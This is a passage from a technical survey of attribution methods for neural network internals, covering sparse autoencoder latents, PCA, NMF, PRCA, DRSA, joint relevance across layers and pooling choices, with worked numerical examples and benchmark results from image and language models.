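where $v_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, $z_i$ is its coefficient, $b_0$ is a constant vector and $e$ is whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. The response to $z_i$ is $v_i^\top c$, so the latent's score is $z_i v_i^\top c$. An inactive latent scores zero. Taking the product of both sides with $c$ shows that the latents' scores, plus those of $b_0$ and $e$, sum to $a^\top c$ however much the directions overlap. Marks and colleagues used dictionaries with 64 times as many latents as dimensions, for which the single-direction formula would count the output 64 times over if the directions were evenly spread.

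Attributing to coefficients removes the double counting, but the scores then depend on which coefficients the encoder produces. For example, a dictionary of (1, 0), (0, 1) and $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ can reconstruct the activation (1, 2) from the two neuron axes, with scores of (3, 2, 0), or from the second axis and the diagonal, with scores of (0, 1, 4). Both sets of scores sum to 5, but their cosine similarity is only 0.13.

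A theorem in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that when activations all lie along one line, infinitely many autoencoders that use only a fixed number of latents at a time can reconstruct them perfectly, and two of these autoencoders can use directions that are almost at right angles to each other. The construction uses pairs of directions that tilt away from the line on opposite sides, so that their components perpendicular to the line cancel. If the output responds to those components, two latents can get huge scores of opposite sign that still add up to the right total. Conservation therefore doesn't guarantee that the individual scores are meaningful.

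### Building blocks and detectors

Marks and colleagues treat directions as building blocks of the activation vector. Other directions are detectors. A concept vector, for instance, usually comes from a linear classifier trained to tell examples of a concept from other inputs, and its product with $a$ measures how strongly the concept is present. For detectors that overlap but are linearly independent, Chormai and colleagues give the score

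$$R_k = (u_k^\top a)(u_k^+ c)$$

where $u_k^+$ is the matching row of the pseudo-inverse, the matrix that recovers the coefficients from any combination of the $u_k$. The formula reads the activation with one set of vectors and rebuilds it with another. If the detectors don't fill the space, a remainder carries the rest.

Treating $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(0,1)$ as building blocks gives scores of 4 and 1 in the example. Treating them as detectors gives 9 and −4. Both pairs sum to 5, and the individual scores would also match if the directions were orthogonal. A researcher who uses non-orthogonal directions therefore has to decide whether they represent things the network detects or parts from which it builds its activations, and make the same choice for every input.

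### What makes the coordinates comparable

The common choices of basis differ in how they try to give each coordinate the same role across inputs.

| Basis | What gives a coordinate its shared meaning | Whether the scores add up to the layer's total |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | The network's own units | Yes |
| Principal components | Variation across a chosen set of inputs | Yes, if one keeps all of them |
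| Non-negative factors | Parts that recur in a chosen set of inputs | Only with a remainder |
| Concept vectors | Examples that people have labelled | Only with the detector formula and a remainder |
| SAE latents | Sparse patterns across a large dataset | Only with coefficients, the constant and the error |

Using neurons as the directions requires no fitting. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) chose them in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* for this simplicity and because they reproduce the activation vector exactly. But many neurons, like the earlier channel for both bright and dark objects, have no single meaning. In a study by Marks and colleagues, crowdworkers rated SAE latents from Pythia-70M, a small language model, as significantly easier to interpret than its neurons. Grouping neurons by meaning helps only to the extent that the labels fit. Chormai and colleagues used an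 existing method that matches each channel of VGG16, an image network, to the concept whose hand-labelled image regions it overlaps most. At one middle layer, the method assigned 114 different concepts, but only 51 met its threshold for a good match.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) show in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that the usual ways of fitting directions all approximate a table of activations, with one row per input, by a table of coefficients times a set of directions. They differ in their constraints. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires orthogonal directions. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) allows no negative numbers in the coefficients or directions. K-means clustering replaces each activation vector with a single typical one, so it can't represent an image that combines two features. Sparse autoencoders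 limit how many coefficients may be nonzero and use a network to compute the coefficients.

Fel and colleagues fitted PCA, NMF and K-means to the last layer of three image networks, for ten classes of photographs. They refitted each method on different subsets of the images and measured how much the directions changed, on a scale where 0 means no change. The change was 0.04 to 0.08 for K-means, 0.14 to 0.17 for NMF and 0.38 to 0.43 for PCA. PCA rebuilt the activations best, but its relative error was still 0.54 to 0.73, compared with 0.57 to 0.75 for NMF. With errors this large, the attribution scores may add up to the network's output for the rebuilt activation vector, but their sum may still be far from the output for the real one.

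The instability of PCA matters less for subspaces than for single directions. If two components explain nearly equal variation, a small change in the data can rotate them within the plane they span, which changes their separate scores but not the relevance of the plane. A more serious problem is that PCA chooses directions by how much the activations vary along them, whether or not that variation affects the output. It can also miss features that every input shares, such as, in an example from Fel and colleagues, a dog's head that appears in every image of a dog class. Two methods from Chormai and colleagues, PRCA and DRSA, address the mismatch with the output by choosing directions for their relevance.

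PCA can also split an activation vector into parts that the network never produces. In the two-neuron example, the part along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ is (−0.5, 0.5), although a layer that replaces negative values with zero cannot output −0.5. NMF avoids this by adding only non-negative parts. Its coefficients are also non-negative, so two inputs never have opposite signs on the same coordinate. Fel and colleagues prefer it as a compromise between accuracy, sparsity and stability.

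Concept vectors have the clearest shared meaning, because people chose the examples that define them. But as with a hand-written list of features, credit for anything that nobody named goes into a remainder. Scores for a remainder are hard to compare, because the same score can come from different directions in different inputs. The error term of a sparse autoencoder has this problem too. In the dictionaries that Marks and colleagues used, it accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, yet removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The share of variance that a dictionary misses is therefore a poor guide to how much credit it misses.

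A fixed autoencoder gives all inputs the same coordinates, but retraining it from a different random start may give different coordinates and different similarities. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) measures how well the dictionaries from such runs match. Removing a penalty on similar directions raised the match but also produced many more duplicate directions, which can inflate the measure. A high match between runs is therefore good evidence of stable coordinates only if the dictionaries contain few duplicates.

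### Sets of neurons across layers

The relevance of a subspace still describes a single layer. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, extend relevance to sets of neurons in several layers. Their basic unit is a walk, a route from input to output with one neuron $n^{(l)}$ in each layer $l$. Its relevance is the output neuron's share of the total, multiplied by the fraction that LRP passes back at each step:

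$$R(n^{(0)},\dots,n^{(L)}) = R(n^{(L)})\prod_{l=1}^{L} R\bigl(n^{(l-1)} \mid n^{(l)}\bigr)$$

Rescaling the fractions at each step makes the relevances of all walks sum to 1. The joint relevance of a set of neurons is the total relevance of all walks that pass through the set in every layer where it has members. For a single neuron, this is its ordinary LRP score as a share of the output. Dividing the joint relevance by the relevance of one neuron in the set gives a conditional relevance, which is closely analogous to a conditional probability.

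Joint relevance can distinguish the two images in the earlier example, where either a shape detector or a colour detector can activate the same channel. If the channel has a relevance of 0.8 for both images, its joint relevance with the shape detector is 0.8 for the image that activated the shape detector and 0 for the other.

Listing every walk would be impractical. Xiong and colleagues tested a small network for handwritten digits with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 256 and 128 neurons, and 10 outputs. Even this network has about 257 million walks. One backward pass gives the same sum if it drops everything outside the set at each chosen layer.

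They compared joint relevance with the effect of removing neurons. For two neurons, they added the drops in output from removing each one alone, then subtracted the drop from removing both. The result measures how much the two contributions overlap. Over pairs in the two hidden layers, joint relevance had a correlation of 0.95 with this measure, compared with 0.46 for the sum of the neurons' ordinary LRP scores. Including an input pixel as a third member lowered the correlation to 0.45. For pairs of channels in VGG16 it was 0.53, while none of the simpler scores exceeded 0.05. For clusters of positions in VGG16 it was 0.40, only slightly higher than the 0.34 from removing both clusters together. The simpler scores were not designed to measure overlap, so the large gaps partly reflect the choice of test.

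The neurons' relevance sums to 1 within each layer, but adding it across several layers would count every walk once per layer. Xiong and colleagues therefore also define an additive version, which divides each walk's relevance equally among its neurons so that the scores of all neurons in the network sum to 1. Unlike probability, relevance can also be negative, so walks with opposite signs can cancel and leave a neuron with zero relevance even though much of the computation passes through it.

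Normalising also removes differences in magnitude between inputs. If the logit for a class is 2 for one image and 20 for another, a neuron that contributes half of the logit each time has the same normalised relevance for both, although it contributes 1 to the first logit and 10 to the second.

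## How many dimensions to keep

The length of an attribution vector depends on which layer researchers use, whether they pool over positions, and how many directions they keep. They usually decide in that order, because only some layers have positions to pool and the useful directions differ between layers. To give a sense of the sizes involved, VGG16 processes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels in five stages.

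| Point in VGG16 | Positions | Channels | Numbers per image | Numbers after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 224 × 224 | 3 | 150,528 | 3 |
| End of stage 1 | 224 × 224 | 64 | 3,211,264 | 64 |
| End of stage 2 | 112 × 112 | 128 | 1,605,632 | 128 |
| End of stage 3 | 56 × 56 | 256 | 802,816 | 256 |
| End of stage 4 | 28 × 28 | 512 | 401,408 | 512 |
| End of stage 5 | 14 × 14 | 512 | 100,352 | 512 |

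The vector at an internal layer can be longer than the input. The first stage has 21 times as many numbers as the input, and the last still has two thirds as many. Pooling removes the most, reducing 100,352 numbers to 512. Reducing the 512 channels to a few directions removes far fewer numbers, but it determines what the remaining ones mean.

### Choosing the layer

Later layers tend to have more channels that people can name. In VGG16, Chormai and colleagues found good matches for 96 hand-labelled concepts at the end of stage 5 and 51 at the end of stage 4. The number of objects rose from 10 to 31 and scenes from 1 to 11, but textures only rose from 22 to 24. A researcher comparing images by the objects in them therefore has more concepts to use at stage 5, while stage 4 is about as good for textures.

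The drawback of a late layer is that little of the network remains after it. At the last layer of a ResNet, where the remaining steps are linear, the attribution vector for a class is just the pooled activation vector with each channel multiplied by a fixed weight. The network therefore uses a given activation the same way for every image, so two images' attributions for that class differ only because their channel activations differ.

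At a middle layer, two inputs can differ both in which features are active and in how strongly the output responds to those features. Suppose stripes raise the "zebra" logit only when the image also contains the shape of a horse. At a layer that detects stripes and shapes separately, the logit's response to stripes is large for a zebra and near zero for a striped sofa. By the last layer, the network has already combined stripes and shape, so the two images differ only in whether a "zebra-like" channel is active.

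No single depth suits every class, as Anders and colleagues found with swimming trunks and laptops. A late layer can also hide an earlier difference, as in the example of the shape and colour detectors. It therefore helps to compute attribution vectors at two or more depths.

### What pooling removes

The clearest thing pooling loses is where each feature appears. If a network has to decide whether a circle is to the left of a square, the pooled scores for "circle" and "square" may be the same whether the answer is yes or no.

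In text, pooling similarly loses word order. Before a transformer's first attention layer, the activation vectors for "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" have the same sum, because the sentences contain the same tokens. Attention then mixes information about neighbouring words into each token's activations, so the sums can differ at later layers. Pooling at those layers therefore loses less information about word order.

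Opposing contributions also cancel. A channel that adds 5 to the output in one corner of an image and subtracts 5 in another gets a pooled score of 0, the same as a channel that was never active. Pooling the positive and negative scores separately avoids this and still preserves the total, but it doubles the vector from 512 numbers to 1,024.

Sum pooling preserves conservation. Average pooling divides the total by the number of positions, which scales images of the same size equally but shrinks the vectors of long texts relative to those of short ones. This scaling affects Euclidean distance but not cosine similarity. Max pooling keeps only the strongest position, so it does not preserve conservation.

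### Pooling over a whole turn of conversation

The best recent evidence on what pooling loses concerns activations, not attributions. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, summarises an experiment with sparse autoencoders on chat transcripts. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) give the details in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*. They averaged the activation vectors of the language model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct over each turn (one message from the user or the assistant) and trained an autoencoder on the averages. They trained a second autoencoder on individual tokens and then pooled its latents over each turn. Both methods gave each turn a list of up to 128 latents, each with a short description written by a language model.

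A second language model then read the descriptions and tried to pick the right turn from ten candidates. It succeeded 74% of the time with the turn-averaged latents and 95% with the per-token ones, compared with 10% for guessing. But Anthropic reports that the judge considered the turn-averaged list the more complete description of a turn in 77% of comparisons. In the full paper, the figure is 79.7% against per-token latents pooled by taking the maximum.

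Both lists are pooled, so the comparison is between pooling before and after the autoencoder. Taking the maximum of the per-token latents keeps any latent that was strongly active on even one word, and rare words are a good way to identify a text. Summing the per-token latents instead lowered the success rate from 95% to 87%. Averaging the activations before encoding them removes most word-level detail and leaves what persists through the turn.

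In one example, the assistant said the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The top per-token latents were about digits and numerical reasoning, while the top turn-averaged latents included "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". Der and colleagues picked this example by hand to illustrate the contrast, so we can't tell from it how often turn averaging reveals an error.

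When to pool therefore depends on the comparison. Early averaging seems better for grouping conversations by their general character, but it would probably remove the evidence needed to find the one conversation in which an unusual word mattered.

An averaged activation vector is also an unusual input for the components that process it. The per-token autoencoder had a relative error of 0.162 on single tokens but 0.355 on turn averages. A network's remaining layers were likewise trained on single-token activations, so attributing their output on an averaged vector would explain a computation the model never performs. Computing the attribution at every position and then pooling the scores avoids this problem.

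Der and colleagues tested scores for how much latents at one layer contribute to latents at a later one. For per-token latents, they multiplied activation by gradient at each token and averaged the products over the turn. For turn-averaged latents, they multiplied the single activation by the average gradient. They checked the 40 largest scores in each of 300 conversations by adding a small amount of the earlier latent's direction to every token in its turn. Both types of score nearly always predicted the sign of the effect, but the per-token scores ranked the sizes of the effects more accurately. Both types became less accurate as conversations got longer.

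Pooling did less harm in a coarser test. A system prompt had 12 paragraphs with different instructions, and each of eight questions targeted one of them. The targeted paragraph's share of the attribution was higher than with a neutral question in all eight cases, for both types of latent. The increases were small, between 0.3 and 1.9 percentage points, but nearly the same for the two types.

### Choosing directions by their relevance

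After choosing a layer and a way to pool, researchers can replace the channels with fewer directions. PCA picks the directions along which activations vary most. Chormai and colleagues' principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) instead picks the directions that contribute most to the output.

As before, $a$ is the activation vector and $c$ is the output's response to it. If the $d$ columns of $U$ are orthogonal unit vectors, the relevance of the subspace they span is $(U^\top a)^\top(U^\top c)$. PRCA finds the $U$ with the highest average relevance over a set of inputs:

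$$\max_U\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[(U^\top a)^\top(U^\top c)\bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad U^\top U = I_d$$

The relevance is a single number, so it equals its own trace, and the factors inside a trace can rotate. This moves the data into one matrix:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[a^\top U U^\top c\bigr] = \operatorname{Tr}\bigl(U^\top\, \mathbb{E}[c a^\top]\, U\bigr)$$

Transposing the matrix in the middle doesn't change the trace, so the average of the matrix and its transpose gives the same value:

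$$\tfrac12 \operatorname{Tr}\bigl(U^\top \Sigma\, U\bigr),\qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}\bigl[a c^\top + c a^\top\bigr]$$

Because $\Sigma$ is symmetric, it has a full set of orthogonal eigenvectors, directions that it only stretches or flips. Setting the derivative of the constrained problem to zero gives the eigenvalue equation $\Sigma U = U\Lambda$, where the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds the eigenvalues. The solution is the $d$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ has an average relevance of $\lambda/2$.

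PCA without centring solves the same problem with $a$ in place of $c$, so its matrix is proportional to $\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$. The eigenvalues of that matrix are never negative, and every extra direction captures more of the activations. Because $\Sigma$ can have negative eigenvalues, the average relevance of the PRCA subspace rises with $d$ while the eigenvalues are positive, then falls until it reaches the layer's true total at $d = D$. The peak only marks where the remaining directions start to contribute negatively to the output on average. The relevance of those directions may still differ between inputs.

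A layer with two neurons shows how PCA and PRCA can disagree. Suppose the output is $2a_2$, so that $c = (0, 2)$, and two inputs have activations (4, 1) and (−4, 1). The first neuron varies most, and PCA's first direction is (1, 0), which has no effect on the output. In $\Sigma$, the first neuron's entries cancel between the two inputs:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

PRCA's first direction is therefore (0, 1), with an average relevance of 2, which is the whole output.

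The cancellation depends on the data. If both inputs had activations of (4, 1), the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ would be 10.25 and −6.25, and PRCA's first direction would be about (0.62, 0.79), halfway between the directions of the activation vector and the response. Its relevance would be 5.12, although the output is only 2, and the other direction would have a relevance of −3.12. The first direction would include a neuron that doesn't affect the output, because that neuron is always strongly active.

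The same thing happens whenever the response is constant, as at the last layer of a ResNet. If $\mu$ is the average activation vector, then $\Sigma = \mu c^\top + c\mu^\top$, which has at most one positive eigenvalue. PRCA then gives one direction halfway between $\mu$ and $c$ and one with negative relevance. The others all have eigenvalue zero, so PRCA can't rank them. PRCA can find several useful directions for a logit only at a layer where the response varies between inputs.

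Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*, changed the method in two ways that address this. They measure activations from their average, which removes the contribution of a neuron that is always equally active. They also add two terms to the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(U^\top a)^\top(U^\top c)\bigr] + \tfrac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}\|U^\top a\|^2 + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\|U^\top c\|^2$$

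With these terms, no direction can lower the total. A small $\beta$ makes the result close to PCA, and a large one makes it depend mostly on the response. $\beta$ is set so that neither activations nor responses dominate merely because their numbers are larger. But a direction can again rank highly because the activations vary along it, even if the output doesn't respond.

Small networks trained with these subspaces to imitate a large network on a few classes were more accurate than those trained with earlier methods that also match internal layers. This suggests that the subspaces contain much of what the large network needs for those classes. But the training method also aligned the two networks' layers in a new way, which may explain part of the gain.

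### One direction against the whole layer

Chormai and colleagues tested PRCA by removing parts of images. For each class, they fitted the directions to 10,000 activation vectors, taken from 20 random positions in each of 500 training images. They then attributed the subspace's relevance back to the pixels of new images to get a heatmap, and removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels from most to least relevant. An inpainting program filled each gap from its surroundings. The score is the area under the curve of the class's logit as patches are removed. Lower is better, because the logit falls quickly if the patches ranked most relevant contain the evidence the network uses.

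The following scores are for a single direction. They are averaged over 50 classes from ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, except for ResNet18, whose scores are averaged over seven scene classes. The two versions of VGG16 have the same design but different trained weights, from the TorchVision (TV) and NetDissect (ND) collections. NFNet-F0 is a more recent and more accurate image network.

| Network and attribution method | Whole layer | PRCA | Most relevant channel | PCA | Random direction |
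|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16-TV, LRP | 5.97 | 5.36 | 7.67 | 7.92 | 9.28 |
| VGG16-ND, LRP | 4.98 | 4.91 | 6.81 | 6.45 | 8.22 |
| NFNet-F0, LRP | 3.75 | 3.84 | 4.55 | 6.64 | 5.46 |
| VGG16-TV, Shapley | 5.30 | 5.75 | 7.30 | 6.07 | 8.82 |
| VGG16-ND, Shapley | 4.98 | 5.56 | 6.93 | 5.85 | 8.06 |
| ResNet18, LRP | 3.60 | 3.80 | 3.98 | 3.89 | 4.81 |

PRCA was better than every other single direction in all six settings, although on ResNet18 its differences from PCA and from the best channel were smaller than the error bar of 0.42. Only a linear step follows the layer in ResNet18, which leaves PRCA with less information to use than in the other settings.

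One PRCA direction clearly beat the whole layer of 512 channels only on VGG16-TV with LRP. On VGG16-ND with LRP the two were about equal, and in the other four settings the whole layer scored better, though only narrowly on NFNet. So a single direction can preserve most of the information needed for a heatmap, but it generally isn't an improvement over the whole layer.

Chormai and colleagues attribute the better result on VGG16-TV to inhibition. The first PRCA direction had an average total relevance of 13.63, compared with 11.47 for the whole layer, so the other 511 directions together contributed about −2.2. In their view, these negative contributions hide mildly relevant parts of the image in the ordinary heatmap.

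The two-neuron example is a reason to be cautious about this, though it may be right. PRCA's first direction also had more relevance than the total in that example, even though nothing in the network inhibited the output. The negative remainder came from the choice of direction. The Shapley results also show that more relevance doesn't ensure a better heatmap. On VGG16-TV, the first direction had a relevance of 44.69, compared with 17.22 for the whole layer, yet its heatmaps were worse.

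With LRP on VGG16-TV, PRCA had the lowest score throughout the range of directions tested. The first few directions did better than the whole layer. This advantage must disappear as more directions are kept, because keeping all 512 is the same as using the whole layer, which scores 5.97.

These tests don't show how many directions to keep for comparing inputs. With one direction, the pooled attribution vector is a single number, and the cosine similarity between any two images is 1 or −1. PRCA also maximises *average* relevance, which favours features that most images in a class share. Comparisons within a class depend on the differences between images, which may lie in directions with low average relevance. One safeguard is to keep the total relevance of the discarded directions as an extra coordinate. If that coordinate is large, or if the similarities between inputs change when $d$ increases,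 the subspace is too small for the comparison.

### Splitting the layer into several subspaces

PRCA separates relevant directions from the rest, but it doesn't separate the reasons for a prediction from each other. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), also from Chormai and colleagues, divides the whole activation space into $K$ orthogonal subspaces, each meant to capture a different reason. DRSA keeps every direction, so the relevances of the $K$ subspaces add up to the total.

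Let $R_{k,n}$ be the relevance of subspace $k$ for data point $n$. DRSA sets negative relevances to zero and takes a quadratic mean over the $N$ data points:

$$m_k = \sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{n}\max(0, R_{k,n})^2}$$

It then chooses the subspaces that maximise

$$\Bigl(\frac1K\sum_k \sqrt{m_k}\Bigr)^2$$

The squares in the first formula favor subspaces that matter a lot for some data points and little for others. Relevances of 2 and 0 have a quadratic mean of 1.41, while relevances of 1 and 1 have a quadratic mean of 1. The square roots in the second formula favor a balance between subspaces over one subspace dominating. Values of $m_k$ of 4 and 4 give an objective of 4, while 8 and 0 give 2.

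Unlike PRCA, this problem has no closed-form solution. The algorithm starts from a random set of orthogonal directions and alternates between improving the objective and making the directions orthogonal again. Chormai and colleagues ran it three times and kept the best result. Separate runs could therefore produce different subspaces for the same network, so before relying on similarities between inputs, it would be sensible to check that they hold up when the algorithm is rerun from a new random start.

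DRSA was tested by making a separate heatmap for each of four subspaces, listing the image patches for each heatmap, and removing patches from all four lists in parallel. The score is low if the heatmaps highlight different parts of the image that all matter. On VGG16-TV with LRP, DRSA scored 2.81 and an ordinary heatmap scored 5.97. Four random subspaces scored 4.07, so most of DRSA's improvement over the ordinary heatmap came from having several lists. Subspaces made from channels grouped by their labelled concepts scored 3.36.

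DRSA usually still outperformed a version fitted to activations alone when the number of subspaces was changed from 4 to 2, 8 or 16, and at two other layers. This shows that the result doesn't depend on using 4 subspaces, but it doesn't show how many reasons there are for the network's predictions. Heatmaps also score higher on the test when they highlight different places, so the test would miss two reasons that apply to the same part of an image, such as the colour and texture of a wing.

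In these tests each class had its own subspaces, so the second score for a zebra was unrelated to the second score for a carton. To compare classes, they fitted eight subspaces jointly to six kinds of butterfly, using 125 training images of each. They counted a subspace as typical of a class if the 75th percentile of its relevance within the class was above the 85th percentile of its relevance across all the butterflies.

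This rule gave ten matches. Six subspaces each matched at most one kind of butterfly, and two were shared. One shared subspace responded to yellow surfaces and was typical of both ringlet and sulphur butterflies. The other responded to white dots on monarchs and admirals. With eight numbers per image, a reader can see which visual features different classes share, which would be hard to see from 512 channel scores.

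A few subspaces can also reveal a shortcut. VGG16 relies partly on watermarks of Chinese characters to recognise cartons. When Chormai and colleagues fitted four subspaces to that class, one captured the watermark. Relevance in that subspace separated images that had the watermark from those that didn't with a score of 0.909, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best of four clusters of ordinary heatmaps scored 0.842.

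They then subtracted that subspace's excess relevance from the carton logit. On a test of five similar classes, with watermarks added to a quarter of the images that weren't cartons, this raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Retraining the last layer on watermarked images raised it by 4.8 points, but requires someone to know about the watermark beforehand. DRSA only needs a person to look at four heatmaps and recognise that one is suspicious.

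### Structure in the data and structure in the model

PCA, ordinary sparse autoencoders and the activation-only version of DRSA choose directions without measuring what later layers do with them. A general objection is that such methods may find patterns in the data that the model doesn't use.

This can happen in several ways. Sand and sea often appear in the same photographs, so their activations rise and fall together. PCA may then find a single "beach" direction, even if later layers use only the sand feature. Or a network may represent a bird's size and the direction it faces as two separate features. An autoencoder trained to keep few latents active may instead learn four latents, one for each combination, such as "large and facing left", because each image then needs one active latent instead of two.

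The network's arithmetic can also create misleading directions. Suppose five neurons together approximate a curved function of brightness, and the next layer uses only one weighted sum of them. The other four dimensions also vary with brightness and may look meaningful, but nothing downstream depends on them.

This problem occurred in the PRCA experiments. On NFNet, the first PCA direction had an average relevance of −2.22 for the correct class, compared with 6.57 for the whole layer. The direction along which activations were largest therefore contributed negatively to the prediction, and its heatmaps were worse than those of a random direction.

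Activation-only methods do better in the DRSA experiments. On VGG16-TV with LRP, subspaces fitted to activations alone scored 3.20, compared with 2.81 for DRSA and 4.07 for random subspaces (lower is better), which is about 70% of DRSA's gain over random. This share ranged from about 40% to 100% across all six settings, with the two methods tied on NFNet. Choosing directions without the response is much riskier if researchers keep one direction and discard the rest than if they divide up the whole space.

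Researchers can also test a direction by removing it from the activations and checking whether the output changes. In the two-neuron example, removing PCA's first direction leaves the output unchanged, which shows that PCA picked a direction the model doesn't use. But a direction can pass this test just because it overlaps with one the model does use. For example, removing (0.62, 0.79) from the activation (4, 1) changes the output a lot, even though the output depends only on the second neuron.

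PRCA used the gradient and still found that direction, so using gradients doesn't fully answer the objection. $\Sigma$ still contains the activations, which bias the directions towards whatever is common in the data. The gradient of one logit also can't separate features that the logit combines. If the logit responds to both the size of a bird and its direction, $c$ contains a single weighted mixture of the two. Separating them requires responses from many later units, some of which may respond to only one of the features.

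### The Local Interaction Basis

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) drops directions in two stages at each layer, working backwards through the network from the final layer. It first applies PCA to the activations, drops directions with almost no variation and rescales the rest to have equal variance. It then computes the gradient of every feature in the next layer with respect to every remaining direction, for many inputs, and stacks these gradients in one matrix. A singular value decomposition of the matrix gives new orthogonal directions, ordered by how strongly they affect the next layer, and the method drops those with almost no effect.

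The Local Interaction Basis and PRCA differ in how they treat sign, as well as in the number of outputs. PRCA multiplies activation by response, so positive and negative contributions can cancel, and a direction that strongly lowers the output ranks last. The Local Interaction Basis ranks directions by the size of their effect, regardless of sign, which is better for comparing inputs if the model distinguishes them partly through inhibition.

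The method worked best on small networks. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Across the five networks, they counted about 14 directions from PCA in the middle layer that had no apparent use in later layers, compared with 3 from the new basis. However, neither basis was consistently better at giving each remaining direction a single frequency. Frequencies are the natural units of the algorithm that these networks learn.

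In small networks trained to classify tiny photographs, one direction of the new basis separated animals from vehicles in each layer, while PCA spread the distinction over several directions. In the final layer, this direction alone separated the two groups with a score of 0.932, close to the 0.946 of the network's own output. The true label explained only 54% of the variation along it, so the direction might have had another function. But setting each image's value along it to the average for the image's true group raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which suggests that much of the remaining variation was noise.

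The results did not carry over to language models. In GPT2-small, the first four directions mostly encoded a token's position in the text, as did PCA's. A random sample of the other directions was no easier to interpret than PCA's. The new basis needed fewer connections between layers to preserve the model's performance, but the difference was small and inconsistent.

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the failure comes from allowing no more directions than the layer has dimensions. If a language model represents many more features than it has dimensions, no rotation of the axes can give each feature its own coordinate, even if the rotation is chosen using information about later layers. This would also limit PRCA and DRSA, which use orthogonal directions. Each coordinate would mix several features, so two inputs could match on it for different reasons, though this wouldn't make the scores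 themselves wrong.

A more recent method, from *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), decomposes the model's weights instead of its activations, into components meant to read particular features from activation space and write others to it. The method still uses activations to determine which components matter for an input, on the assumption that a component aligned with an unused feature will end up with a small norm. If that assumption fails, patterns that exist only in the data could enter this decomposition too.

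## Reducing a layer to a few visual features

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and colleagues argue that single pixels are a poor unit for attribution, because a pixel means little without its neighbours and changes with brightness and contrast. They instead measure how much a floppy-ear detector in the image network GoogLeNet raised the logit for "Labrador retriever". They compute each score as gradient times activation, with a baseline of zero. Summing the scores over channels shows where the evidence was but mixes everything the network detected there, while summing over positions loses the locations. Keeping every position and channel separate leaves tens of thousands of scores, too many to read.

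Their solution was to group channels that tend to be active together, using non-negative matrix factorization (NMF).

### How the factorization works

NMF starts from a table $A$ of activations, with one row per position and one column per channel. If there are several images, their rows go into the same table. The method approximates the table by a product of two smaller ones:

$$A \approx U W^\top, \qquad U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0$$

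Each column of $W$ is a direction in activation space. Each row of $U$ holds the coefficients for one position, which measure how much of each direction that position contains. The algorithm chooses both tables to minimise the squared difference between $A$ and its reconstruction from them. NMF requires activations that aren't negative, so researchers usually apply it just after a step that replaces negative values with zero.

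Here is a table with four positions and three channels:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2&1&0\\4&2&0\\0&0&3\\2&1&3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0\\2&0\\0&1\\1&1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2&1&0\\0&0&3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first two channels always have activations in the ratio 2 to 1, so a single direction covers both. The activation vector is a weighted sum of the directions, so each direction's score is its coefficient times the output's response to it, $u_i\,w_i^\top c$. If the response at the last position is $c = (3, -1, 2)$, the two directions score 5 and 6, while the three channels score 6, −1 and 6. Both sets of scores sum to 11.

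For a new input, researchers can keep $W$ fixed and solve only for the non-negative coefficients that fit best. An activation vector of (2, 2, 3) gets coefficients of 1.2 and 1, leaving a remainder of (−0.4, 0.8, 0). With the same response, the two directions each score 6 and the remainder scores −2, for a total of 10.

Olah and colleagues fitted NMF to one image at a time. Their example code splits a layer into six groups for a photograph of a dog and a cat. Two groups score about 3.75 each for "Labrador retriever" and slightly below zero for "tiger cat", while another scores −2.1 and 0.8 for the same classes. The scores for the two classes can be compared because both use the same groups. But the groups describe only that photograph, and Olah and colleagues warn against reusing them on another, so comparing inputs requires fitting NMF to all of them together.

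Researchers also have to choose the number of directions. *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) describes a system that tries every number from 6 to 16 and scores each result. The score is higher when the patches that most strongly match a direction come mainly from one class, and lower when the directions cover some classes much better than others. This suits a classifier, but features that several classes share lower the score, and those may be the features a researcher most wants when comparing classes.

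### An agent that plays CoinRun

In 2020, Jacob Hilton and four colleagues applied these tools to an agent that plays CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. A character starts at the left of a level, avoids buzzsaws and moving enemies, and collects a coin at the right end. The agent's network takes one 64-by-64-pixel image at a time as input and has two kinds of output. The policy gives a probability for each possible action, and the value function estimates the chance of reaching the coin, discounted slightly for delay. Hilton and colleagues attributed the value function, so a positive score means that a feature raised the estimated chance of success.

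They used the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels, because they found features at the other layers much harder to interpret. They computed attributions using integrated gradients along the straight line from zero. They had built the network without residual connections, so everything that reaches the output passes through this layer, as conservation requires. They approximated the integral coarsely, using ten evenly spaced points ending at the actual activations. The same rule gave 3.3 instead of 3 in the earlier product example.

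They first fitted 16 directions to activations from a few thousand frames. To find out what a direction represented, they looked at the image patches where it was strongest. One direction matched coins, another buzzsaws, and a third either buzzsaws or platforms. Most of the others matched scenery, such as walls, steps, the ends of platforms and the edges of the screen.

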